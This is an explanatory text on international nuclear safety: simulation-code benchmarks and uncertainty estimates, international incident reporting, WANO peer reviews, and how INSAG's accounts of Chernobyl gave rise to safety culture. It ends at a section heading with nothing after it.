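Part of the scatter comes from the people running the codes. Five of the BEMUSE teams, from South Korea, the Czech Republic, Turkey, Spain and Italy, used versions of the American code RELAP5 but got different results. Specialists call this the user effect and have seen it in every standard problem.

Users get different results because they have to make many choices. The BEMUSE teams represented LOFT with between 82 and 673 nodes and its core with between 1 and 12 channels. They also chose among each code's optional models, and some made mistakes. When the organisers asked everyone to reduce the heat conductivity of the gap between fuel and cladding, the German team raised it instead, and its calculated peak temperature fell by 93 kelvin.

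In the same exercise, teams also disagreed about the effect of changing the inputs. Each team varied inputs such as the fuel's conductivity and the maximum power of a rod by the same amounts. The largest resulting increase in peak temperature was 270 kelvin for one French team and 731 kelvin for one of the Czech teams. For some inputs, one or two teams found that the temperature moved in the opposite direction from everyone else's. The organisers had chosen some extreme values, outside the range for which anyone had tested the codes, so these differences are larger than they would be in an ordinary licence application.

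The CSNI's groups tried several remedies. Code developers publish user guidelines that recommend, for example, how finely to divide each part of the reactor. The BEMUSE organisers also set criteria that a model had to meet before its results counted. In the programme's second half, the teams calculated an accident at a full-size plant. The organisers provided a ready-made RELAP5 model, a spreadsheet of the main dimensions for teams using other codes, and common requirements for dividing up the plant, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase IV Report* (2008).

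These measures did not remove the user effect. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency still found significant differences between the teams' basic calculations at the end of the programme, and concluded that the user's skill and experience remained important. Standardising the models also has a drawback, because an error in a shared description of the plant will affect every team that starts from it.

### Estimating the error

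A regulator who accepts a realistic calculation needs a margin of error as well as a best estimate. In the third phase of BEMUSE, ten teams tried to calculate this margin for L2-5. Nine listed the inputs they were unsure of, gave each a range of plausible values, and ran the code many times, each time with a random value from every range.

The number of runs follows from a short calculation. Suppose a team wants a temperature that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95% mark, so the chance that *N* runs all fall below it is

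0.95^*N*.

With 59 runs, the chance that every result falls below the 95th percentile of possible results is about 4.8%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that its highest result is above that percentile. It needs 59 runs whether there are ten uncertain inputs or a hundred, which makes the method practical for slow codes.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007) calls the results quite satisfactory because eight of the ten teams obtained a range that contained the measured cladding temperatures. But nine teams' ranges were from 100 to 700 kelvin wide. A range of 700 kelvin is likely to contain the measurement even if the code is poor, and gives a regulator little information.

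The formula guarantees 95% confidence only if the team has chosen the right inputs and ranges. Each team varied between 13 and 64 inputs, and the teams often relied on expert judgement for the ranges. Some chose ranges that were too narrow. The method also cannot account for a process that the code leaves out, since changing the inputs will not add it.

### American codes in foreign hands

Half of the BEMUSE calculations of L2-5 used codes developed for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although no American team took part. The Commission shares these codes through bilateral agreements. Its Code Applications and Maintenance Program covers codes that simulate the flow of water and steam, such as RELAP5 and its successor TRACE. A separate programme covers MELCOR, which simulates severe accidents.

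A foreign member pays an annual fee and contributes work, usually by comparing a simulation code's results with experiments and reporting any faults. The Commission publishes many of these assessments and uses them to correct the code. It gets its code tested on foreign facilities and by users who did not write it. The member gets a code that would take many years to develop, which makes the arrangement attractive to countries with a few reactors and a small regulator.

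Members may not pass the code on without the Commission's permission, and American export controls apply. The limits also matter commercially, because a vendor can use the code's accident calculations to design a reactor or to justify running one at higher power.

### What agreement between codes proves

If several teams with different codes get similar answers, a gross mistake by any one of them is less likely, but the answers may still be wrong. Many codes use the same formulas for heat transfer, and their developers have checked them against the same few large experiments. Some codes are also related, such as South Korea's MARS, which was built partly from RELAP5.

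A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each code has a typical error σ, and that the errors of any two codes have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average of *n* codes is then

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If the errors of 14 simulation codes are unrelated, averaging their results reduces the typical error to 27% of a single code's. If the correlation between any two codes' errors is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the typical error of the average is still 73% of a single code's, and adding more codes cannot bring it below 71%.

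In BEMUSE, two teams' calculations agreed closely even though at least one of them was wrong. Two French organisations, the atomic energy commission CEA and IRSN, both calculated L2-5 with the French code CATHARE and got very similar temperature curves. CEA then found a mistake in its figure for friction in one of the emergency injection pipes. After CEA corrected it and IRSN left its own calculation unchanged, the two curves differed more than those of any other teams sharing a code. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency does not say whether IRSN had made the same mistake.

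When every code omits the same physical process, the error is harder to find because no team's result stands out. This happened with the Three Mile Island reactor vessel, where only the steel samples revealed cooling that the codes had left out.

A simulation that matches a small experiment may still be wrong about a full-size reactor. Water took 65 seconds to cool LOFT's short core completely, but would need 200 to 450 seconds in a large power station. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore warned that conclusions from L2-5 might not hold for a real plant. In the second half of BEMUSE, the teams simulated a large pipe break at Zion, a closed power station near Chicago. Their results differed again, and this time there was no measurement to show which team was closest.

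## How do countries tell one another about reactor failures?

When a valve sticks or a pump fails to start at a working plant and the crew recovers, engineers sometimes learn something about the plant that a simulation left out. They call this knowledge operating experience. The IAEA's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008), a report by senior safety experts, deals with precursors, the smaller events that nearly always come before a serious accident. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both had precursors, but the crews on duty did not know the lessons from them.

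### Warnings that did not travel

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, opened and stuck open. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the cooling circuit began to boil, pushing more water up into the tank. The tank's level gauge therefore rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators thought the circuit was too full and cut back the emergency water injection. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor had been running at low power, and the core was unharmed.

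Eighteen months later, the crew at Three Mile Island faced the same failure at nearly full power and made the same mistake. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later argued in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the operators' training was to blame.

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. Two of its engineers, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, understood the danger and urged the company to give its customers clear instructions about emergency injection. Dunn did so 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the company sent out no new instructions. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had disregarded earlier warnings.

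Soviet designers had two warnings about the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. One was a 1975 accident that damaged fuel at Leningrad's first unit. The authorities then limited how far operators could withdraw the control rods. The crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue with the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods in the core, and had to shut the reactor down below 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought these limits were meant to keep power evenly distributed. The reactor's documents did not mention that the emergency shutdown system could increase the power if fewer rods than the limits allowed were in the core.

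In 1983, physicists starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania measured a brief strengthening of the reaction at the bottom of the core when fully withdrawn control rods were inserted. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, which first displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons. The designers told other RBMK plants that they would correct the fault, but they had not done so by the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Dyatlov, who went to prison for his part in the accident, had an obvious interest in blaming the documents, but the Ignalina measurements support him about the flaw.

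These warnings got lost within a single country, where an international system could have done little to help. NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015) treats good national reporting as a precondition for international reporting, because a country cannot pass on what its own authorities have missed or ignored.

### The Incident Reporting System

In 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, the CSNI approved an international system for collecting reports of failures. The NEA ran it on trial from 1980. In 1983 the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power programmes, according to the NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020). The two agencies have run it together since. In 2009 they renamed it the International Reporting System for Operating Experience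 but kept the old abbreviation, IRS.

Each country appoints a national co-ordinator, who decides which events might interest other countries. The original guidelines, attached to OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* Incident Reporting System, set out eight kinds of event to report:

- releases of radioactive material, or doses, above authorised limits;
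- serious faults in safety systems, such as a relief valve that does not work;
- serious deficiencies in design, construction, operation or safety analysis;
- problems that recur or could affect similar plants;
- major action by a regulator in response to an incident;
- near misses;
- unusual external events, such as floods or aircraft crashes;
- incidents that attract public interest and bear directly on plant safety.

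The Davis-Besse incident would have qualified as both a valve failure and a near miss, and the Ignalina measurement as a design deficiency. But reporting is voluntary, and OECD recommendations are not legally binding. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a later treaty, requires its members to share important experience through existing channels, but leaves much to their judgement.

If other plants need to know quickly, a co-ordinator can send a short report within a month of the event. The main report describes what happened, its causes and safety significance, what the plant has done about it and what others can learn. Under the original guidelines, this report was normally due within three months. Co-ordinators also add standard codes, such as those for poor verbal communication or a failure to follow procedures, so that engineers can search for similar events.

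The two agencies give passwords only to people who need the reports for their work. They say that keeping the reports from the public encourages plants to disclose details they might otherwise leave out. Under the original rules, a national authority could pass a routine report to others in its country for official purposes. If the reporting country marked a report "Confidential", only named recipients could see it, and they needed that country's permission to share it.

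The agencies count 35 participating countries, although their list has 36 names, including China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia. Membership is therefore much broader than that of most joint projects. A regulator in Pakistan, for example, can learn from a valve failure in France. Governments probably accept this more readily than sharing test data as widely, because a description of a failure usually helps a competitor less than measurements on a new fuel.

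By the time of the 2020 report, the system held more than 4,300 reports, including 246 submitted for 2015 to 2017. Human performance played a part in 153 of those 246. The annual number peaked at 231 in 1985 and has been around 80 since the mid-2000s. With about 450 reactors operating worldwide, that is one report per reactor every five or six years. The agencies warn against inferring a change in safety from these figures, because the number also depends on what countries choose to submit.

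### From Barsebäck to American plants

An event in Sweden shows how lessons from a reactor failure can spread. On 28 July 1992, while operators were restarting the Barsebäck 2 reactor, a safety valve opened by mistake. The jet of steam tore mineral wool insulation from nearby pipes, and water carried some of it into the pool that supplies the emergency pumps. After about an hour, the fibres clogged the strainers that keep debris out of those pumps. Designers had assumed that the strainers would work for at least ten hours without cleaning. After a pipe break, such clogging could have deprived the core of cooling.

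The Swedish regulator closed five reactors until their owners had improved the strainers. About two months after the event, the American regulator described it in a notice to its own plants. In 1996 it asked owners of boiling water reactors, the type at Barsebäck, to deal with the problem, and they installed much larger strainers. By then strainers had also clogged at American plants, and regulators had discussed Barsebäck at NEA meetings, so the change was not due to the IRS alone.

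The change took about four years, even with a clear warning. American pressurised water reactors also depend on strainers after a large pipe break, but their owners did not receive a comparable request until 2004.

### Emergencies and public ratings

A report that arrives a month after an accident is too late to protect people downwind. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, and radiation monitors at a Swedish power station raised the alarm two days later. In September 1986 the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires states that join to immediately notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a release might affect, and to share what they know about the release, the weather and their own protective measures.

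The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is for explaining events to the public. Experts convened by the IAEA and the NEA designed it in 1989, drawing on French and Japanese scales. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7.

| | IRS | Early Notification Convention | INES |
|---|---|---|---|
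| Purpose | To prevent a repetition | To protect people in other countries | To explain how serious an event is |
| Typical event | A failure with lessons for other plants | An accident whose release may cross a border | Any event involving radiation that may concern the public |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Binding on states that have joined | Voluntary |
| Timing | Weeks or months | Immediately | Soon after the event |
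| Readers | Approved specialists | Governments and the IAEA | Anyone |

An event's INES rating is a poor guide to what engineers can learn from it. The clogged strainers at Barsebäck harmed nobody, but they led to changes at plants in several countries.

National authorities can also post short reports on a public website hosted by the IAEA, though the authorities remain responsible for the content. Some reports cover events that did not involve a reactor. For example, Iran's regulator reported air and missile strikes on a steel factory that used sealed radioactive sources (IAEA, 2026).

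### Counting rare failures

Engineers can learn from a single event report that a problem exists, but not how often to expect it. Safety assessors need that frequency most for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several components meant to back each other up.

Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as contaminated fuel, the chance becomes

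0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006,

or about six times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. A single plant may never see such a failure, and even a country with many reactors may see too few to estimate the 5% reliably.

Several countries therefore began pooling their records in the 1990s, in what became the NEA's International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange. Members of other NEA projects have collected records of fires, faulty computer systems and damaged pipes. By 2011 the pipe database held more than 3,700 events, according to the NEA's 2012 review of its joint projects.

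In these projects, a national co-ordinator gathers records from the country's plants, and specialists check that everyone has classified them the same way. Members who contribute data can use the detailed records, while outsiders get general reports. The NEA considers this confidentiality necessary to obtain the details, but it prevents regulators outside a project from examining the records behind the project's conclusions. The NEA's reviewers recommended giving its regulatory and safety working groups regular summaries that leave out proprietary data.

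These databases cover fewer subjects than the IRS but are better suited to statistics. IRS contributors select instructive events, so an engineer cannot reliably calculate a failure rate from the number of reports.

### Missing reports and repeated events

In 2006, experts from eight countries, the IAEA and the European Commission reviewed the international reporting systems. They found that some countries reported only the most serious events, while others included minor ones. Reports could be late, unclear or missing the results of later investigations. They also found no record of whether other plants had made the same repairs. The NEA reprinted their conclusions unchanged in 2015 as a historical record, so some of these faults may no longer exist.

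The review is good evidence of uneven reporting, because the reviewers included people who used the systems. They did not estimate how many events countries had failed to report. That would require comparing the IRS with complete national records, which is hard for anyone outside the nuclear authorities because access is restricted. Operators also exchange event reports through their own association, so operators of other plants may still have learned about an event that is missing from the IRS.

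More direct evidence that plants do not always apply the lessons comes from the reports for 2015 to 2017, among which NEA and IAEA found events similar to those of earlier years. The agencies inferred that plants had not always carried out corrective actions effectively. In some cases the right engineers may never have received the earlier report, or they may have tried a repair that did not work. The 2006 reviewers had noticed that national staff seemed to favour reports about their own type of reactor and could overlook problems that affected others, which may be another reason. The slow response to Barsebäck at pressurised water reactors fits that description.

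In December 1999 a storm drove water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France and disabled safety pumps in underground rooms. The French operator strengthened flood protection at its plants, and foreign specialists knew about the event well. Yet in 2011 most of the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi were still in basements. The Blayais flood had shown that one flood could disable several safety systems at once, although it gave Japanese engineers no information about how high a tsunami might be.

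Such warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. Engineers receive about 80 IRS reports a year, and very few describe a problem that later leads to a disaster. Changing every plant after every report would be impractical, so national staff have to judge which reports matter. The European Union runs a centre in the Netherlands that helps by studying groups of related reports. Japan's regulator reviews IRS reports and uses what it learns in inspections, according to Kataoka's *Operating Experience Feedback Activities in International Organizations*.

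The agencies have also tried to improve the reports. They moved the IRS to a searchable website and issued new instructions in IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022). After a software upgrade in 2023, the IAEA organised its first course to teach national co-ordinators how to choose events and write better reports. Co-ordinators still meet every year to question one another about recent events. At the 2025 meetings, representatives gave more than 20 presentations, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). Participants came from 23 countries, so about a third of those on the 2020 list sent nobody.

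## Why did plant operators let foreign operators inspect them after Chernobyl?

Operators opened their plants to each other because they had learned from Chernobyl that one company's accident could close everyone else's reactors, however well those were run. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last two power reactors in 1990, although neither resembled the one at Chernobyl. To protect itself, an operator needed some influence over how foreign operators ran their plants, and they were unlikely to grant it unless the operator opened its own plant to them.

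A simple calculation shows what operators could gain from checking one another. Suppose there are 100 operators with one plant each, and that an accident costs its owner $10 billion and each of the other 99 operators $1 billion. (The figures are only illustrative.) An improvement that lowers the yearly chance of an accident at one plant by 1 in 10,000 saves its owner an average of

0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million a year,

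but saves all the operators together

0.0001 × ($10 billion + 99 × $1 billion) = $10.9 million a year.

If the safety improvement costs $3 million a year, an owner who counts only its own losses will refuse to pay for it. The other operators would want to persuade that owner to pay, and an agreement to inspect one another gives them a way to try.

### From Three Mile Island to Moscow

American operators had reached this conclusion seven years before Chernobyl. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that 100 plants were cancelled after Three Mile Island and that no new licence was issued for 32 years. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, and had already led companies to cancel orders before the accident.

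The Price-Anderson Act also tied American reactor owners together financially, because every owner has to contribute if the damage from one owner's accident exceeds that owner's insurance. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective*, an opinion piece hostile to the American regulator, that owners realised only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another.

The industry set up INPO in less than six months, according to Wallace, a former nuclear executive. The institute, based in Atlanta, evaluates plants, works on training, analyses failures and helps plants in difficulty. The electricity companies that own the plants pay for it. The title of Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the owners' position.

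After Chernobyl, operators elsewhere modelled the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on INPO. It held its first meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. WANO says it was created because the consequences of an accident are shared. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and an office in London that oversees them. Members do not have to join the nearest centre. China General Nuclear, for example, belongs to the one in Paris.

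WANO began with visits, and within two years staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had visited plants in the West and Western staff had visited every former Soviet plant, according to the World Nuclear Association. After Chernobyl, operators in the East also received much more technical help from the West, which gave them another reason to cooperate.

In a WANO peer review, staff from other operators inspect a plant. An international team carried out the first one in 1992 at Hungary's Paks plant. The 200th was at the South Ukraine plant, according to WANO's members' magazine (WANO, 2003). By the end of 2009, reviewers had visited every commercial nuclear power plant in the world at least once.

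WANO's reviewers had no legal power over the plants they visited. The IAEA notes that WANO is not a regulator and has no direct association with governments. An operator could therefore let in foreign engineers without giving a foreign state any authority over its plant.

### What happens in a peer review

Before the review team arrives, the plant sends information about its operations, which the reviewers use to make a preliminary assessment. They judge the plant against WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, a common set of standards.

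The review team comes from outside the operator's organisation. In July 2026, for instance, a 13-person team from the Moscow Centre reviewed Russia's floating nuclear power plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov*. The review lasted two weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026).

On site, the reviewers watch staff at work and check whether their preliminary assessment was right. Rosatom's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* describes a review at one of the Russian state nuclear company's plants. The team examined equipment reliability, how well departments worked together, whether staff used lessons from failures elsewhere, and how they kept track of the conditions the plant was designed to withstand.

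The team then writes the operator a report on the plant's strengths and the areas it needs to improve. WANO also gives the plant a numerical rating that compares its safety with the rest of the industry's, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Both the report and the rating are confidential.

According to WANO's *Peer review*, the current schedule is one review every four years, with a follow-up after two. If an operator does not act on the findings, WANO can make more visits, write special reports and finally confront the company's board, but it cannot close the plant.

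The visitors also learn from their hosts. In 2012, specialists from Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant joined a WANO technical support mission to Kursk. EuropaWire's *WANO MC technical support mission was held at Kursk NPP* (2012) reports that one participant liked how Kursk organised its checks on incoming deliveries and saw things his own colleagues could use.

WANO also runs such support missions and training, and it shares event reports among operators, separately from the governments' incident reporting system. If the reports reveal a serious pattern, WANO issues recommendations that carry the same weight as those from a peer review. Six days after the Fukushima accident began, it sent its members questions, and within two months every other plant in the world had answered in detail.

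Another team reviews each new reactor before its first chain reaction. Crews at that stage are moving from building a plant to running it, and the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was almost new.

WANO now has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors. Membership is voluntary, according to WANO's *Who are our members*, but every operator of a nuclear power plant belongs.

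### Why American operators act on bad reviews

INPO's reviewers cannot close a plant either, but American owners have stronger reasons to act on their findings. According to the World Nuclear Association, INPO gives each plant one of four grades, and the grade directly affects the plant's insurance premiums. Devanney says it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

The owners' chief executives also pressure one another. They meet several times a year and must attend a session on INPO's evaluations, where the heads of poorly performing plants explain how they will improve. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive says in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

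A third pressure comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the owner to fix its problems. In early 1988, with the reactors still shut, INPO's president blamed the company's management, and the chief executive soon left. Pressure from other operators seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

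American plants improved. In 2010 INPO's chief executive testified that a typical plant in the early 1980s had produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 a typical plant produced 91% and had no automatic shutdowns in a year. He called self-regulation one driving factor. These figures don't isolate INPO's contribution, because the regulator had also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

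WANO lacks two of these three pressures. Its members buy insurance under different national laws, and governments own many of these members, so a poor rating does not affect their premiums in a uniform way. They also answer to many regulators, some much weaker than the American one, and WANO has no formal tie to any of them.

WANO does have access to chief executives, but its access is weaker than in the American system. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, the head of each regional centre's largest member sits on the governing board. The full membership meets only every two years. American chief executives meet more often and run similar companies under the same law, so they can more easily judge one another's excuses.

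### What WANO changed after Fukushima

Before 2011, WANO's reviewers focused on how staff ran a plant and paid little attention to its design or location. They could have found Fukushima Daiichi well run without asking whether a tsunami might flood its emergency generators. WANO later said that the accident there "was not a failure of WANO" but had revealed gaps in its work.

That was a fair description of the reviewers' assignment, but it did not help operators elsewhere. Germany closed eight reactors permanently in 2011, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan was idle. Operators had created WANO to prevent this kind of harm.

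A commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries drew up reforms, and the members approved them unanimously in October 2011. WANO has carried out several of them:

- **Frequency.** WANO's earlier goal was to review each reactor at least once every six years. It moved to a four-year cycle, which it still follows, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency.
- **Company headquarters.** WANO now also reviews how decisions at headquarters affect safety. Nuclear Plant Journal reported in 2018 that every member had received at least one such review and that WANO required another every six years.
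- **Staff.** The plan was to go from 0.3 to 0.8 WANO staff per reactor. WANO's *Paris Centre* says that its staff grew from 40 in 2010 to 157 in December 2025, although some of the growth may be due to new members.

The other changes are harder for outsiders to judge because WANO keeps review results confidential. Reviewers were also supposed to examine preparations for severe accidents and some improvements in plant design, and WANO was to sanction members that did not comply. The public cannot tell how thoroughly reviewers examine these subjects or whether any operator has faced sanctions.

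Even with a four-year cycle, a plant can deteriorate between visits, so WANO has begun collecting around 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter, including whether its maintenance backlog is growing (World Nuclear News, *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*). Members had asked for more frequent feedback (Dalton, 2025, *Global Nuclear Safety Group WANO Rolls Out New Service*).

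### Does secrecy make the reviews better?

Like the agencies that run the incident reporting system, WANO's leaders defend confidentiality by arguing that plants disclose more when the public cannot see the results. WANO's chairman, José Gago, says in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that confidentiality is needed "to create the openness and transparency to help each other".

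Since 1982, the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), which include regulators' staff, have inspected plants at the request of governments. The agency publishes overviews of their findings, such as *OSART Mission Highlights 2016–2018*. As a rough comparison, OSART took about 35 years to complete nearly 200 missions, while WANO completed its first 200 reviews in about 11.

This is consistent with operators preferring a confidential process, but it may also reflect the two organisations' resources and the fact that a government has to request an OSART mission. The number of reviews shows that operators were willing to take part, but not how frank they were with the reviewers.

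Critics object that secrecy protects operators who run their plants badly. For years INPO sent its criticisms of Peach Bottom to the plant's owner, while people living nearby knew nothing about them. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, an American campaign group, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for copies of INPO's reports on plant events. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. The public therefore could not check how the regulator used the reports.

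Confidentiality also lets operators choose what to reveal. After the *Akademik Lomonosov* review, Rosatom announced that the floating plant ranked alongside Russia's best reactors. Outsiders could not check this claim against the report, and an operator with a poor result could keep it private.

Researchers have had little more evidence to work from. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) suggested refinements to the reviews as part of a European research project, but was itself marked confidential to the project's partners.

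The secrecy does less harm where a regulator makes its own inspections and publishes the results, as in the United States. The public can then learn about a bad plant without seeing what its staff told their peers. That protection may be shrinking, because a proposal reported in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) would cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual inspection hours by 40%. A member of the commission's staff told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, who once chaired the commission, pointed to Fukushima, where self-inspections had overlooked safety problems and the government had colluded with the plant's owner. She was criticising weak regulation rather than WANO, but where the regulator is weak, a confidential review may be the only serious inspection a plant gets.

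### The war in Ukraine

Energoatom, the state company that runs Ukraine's nuclear power plants, had belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre from the start but began to move away from it before Russia's full-scale invasion. In 2017 the Moscow and Paris centres reviewed the Rivne plant together, and in October 2019 Energoatom agreed that Paris would handle all its reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

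The invasion turned this into a complete break. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after it began, WANO's board transferred Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris Centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). These included Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had occupied earlier that month. The closed Chernobyl plant, a separate member, left the Moscow Centre that July, complaining in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* that the Moscow Centre had not condemned Russia's actions. Slovakia's operator also moved to Paris in protest, according to Nanias's blog post *WANO pre jadrových vedcov?*.

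Ukrainian engineers can still meet colleagues who run similar reactors, because the Finnish and Hungarian operators of Soviet-designed plants also belong to the Paris Centre. But the Ukrainians have lost a direct link to Russia, which designed their reactors and operates many of the same type.

WANO has kept its Russian members, whereas Russia's membership of the Halden fuel project is suspended. The head of Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear power plants, still sits on WANO's governing board, and the Moscow Centre still carries out reviews. At their 2024 meeting in Abu Dhabi, members resolved that no member plant should become isolated from the rest of the industry. They also promised support to the Zaporizhzhia and Kursk plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*. The motive that brought operators to Moscow in 1989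 also explains why WANO kept its Russian members, since excluding them would not protect anyone else from an accident at a Russian plant.

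## How did safety culture become an international standard?

Operators created WANO to influence how others ran their plants. Governments had no comparable influence over foreign plants, but after Chernobyl they agreed on a common idea, called safety culture, of how people responsible for a plant should behave. It came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts who advise the IAEA's director general. INSAG developed the idea while explaining the Chernobyl accident. It explained the accident twice and reached different conclusions about who was to blame.

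### The first explanation

In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists described the Chernobyl accident to more than 500 experts from 62 countries. INSAG then took a week to write the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1.

The crew had planned to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. During the preparations, the reactor's heat output fell to 30 MW, far below the intended 700 to 1,000 MW. To raise it again, the operators withdrew most of the control rods. They reached only 200 MW but started the test anyway.

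The reactor was unstable at that power. Its cooling water mainly absorbed neutrons, so the chain reaction strengthened when water turned to steam. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it was driving slowed too. More water boiled and the power rose, which boiled still more water.

INSAG accepted the Soviet delegates' claim that the operators had repeatedly broken the rules, and identified the "human element" as the root cause. It also criticised the reactor's design, including its shutdown system. It recommended supplementing written procedures with a "nuclear safety culture", the first use of the term in this field. INSAG warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

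### What changed by 1992

When some foreign analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data, they suggested that the emergency shutdown had made it worse. The control rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and their graphite sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived. Soviet experts acknowledged this effect in 1987, although the designers had known about it since the tests at Ignalina in 1983.

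A former Soviet nuclear official told Nuclear Engineering International that by 1989 he and his colleagues had gathered other evidence against the Vienna account. Two Soviet commissions re-examined the accident, and INSAG published their findings alongside its own revised account in the IAEA report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Several of the alleged violations turned out not to be violations.

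| INSAG's account in 1986 | INSAG's account in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Safety rules banned continuous operation below 700 MW | No such rule existed, although there should have been one |
| The crew broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could approve this, and had done so |
| The crew disabled the automatic shutdown for low water level in the steam drums | The protection remained in place, and the rules would have allowed them to disable it |
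| An automatic shutdown that the crew had blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and it might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The crew left too few control rods in the core | True, but this was more dangerous than the operators or INSAG had understood |

The operators could not easily see how few rods remained. A computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number, and the equipment was about 50 metres from the control desk.

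INSAG still criticised the crew for changing the test on the spot when they should have stopped, and for earlier running the reactor at half power for about 11 hours without emergency cooling. It did not claim to know exactly what had started the surge. Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, rejected even the revised account. *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) disputed INSAG's claim that the water entering the core had been too close to boiling, an assumption he had challenged in a 1987 letter to the IAEA.

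INSAG had proposed the idea of safety culture when it blamed mainly the operators. This revision might have discredited the idea, but INSAG extended it to the reactor's designers, manufacturers and regulator. The regulator had approved a design that fell short of Soviet standards, and was too weak to resist pressure to keep producing electricity. The broader meaning was fairer to the operators, but "poor safety culture" could now explain almost any accident.

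### A definition and its demands

By 1991 the term "safety culture" was in wide use, but specialists did not agree on what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

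INSAG asked governments to give regulators enough money, staff and legal power, to protect them from interference, and to remove commercial and political obstacles to exchanging safety information. Managers had to make clear who was responsible for what, invite outside reviews, and avoid rewarding staff for output alone. They could punish gross negligence, but not in a way that encouraged people to hide mistakes. INSAG expected individuals to question what they were doing, work carefully and tell others what they found.

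INSAG added more than 140 questions to help organisations examine themselves. It asked, for example, what operators would do if they reached a step in a written procedure that seemed wrong, and how often production interfered with training. It also asked designers which international standard problems their analysts had taken part in.

### From advice to a treaty

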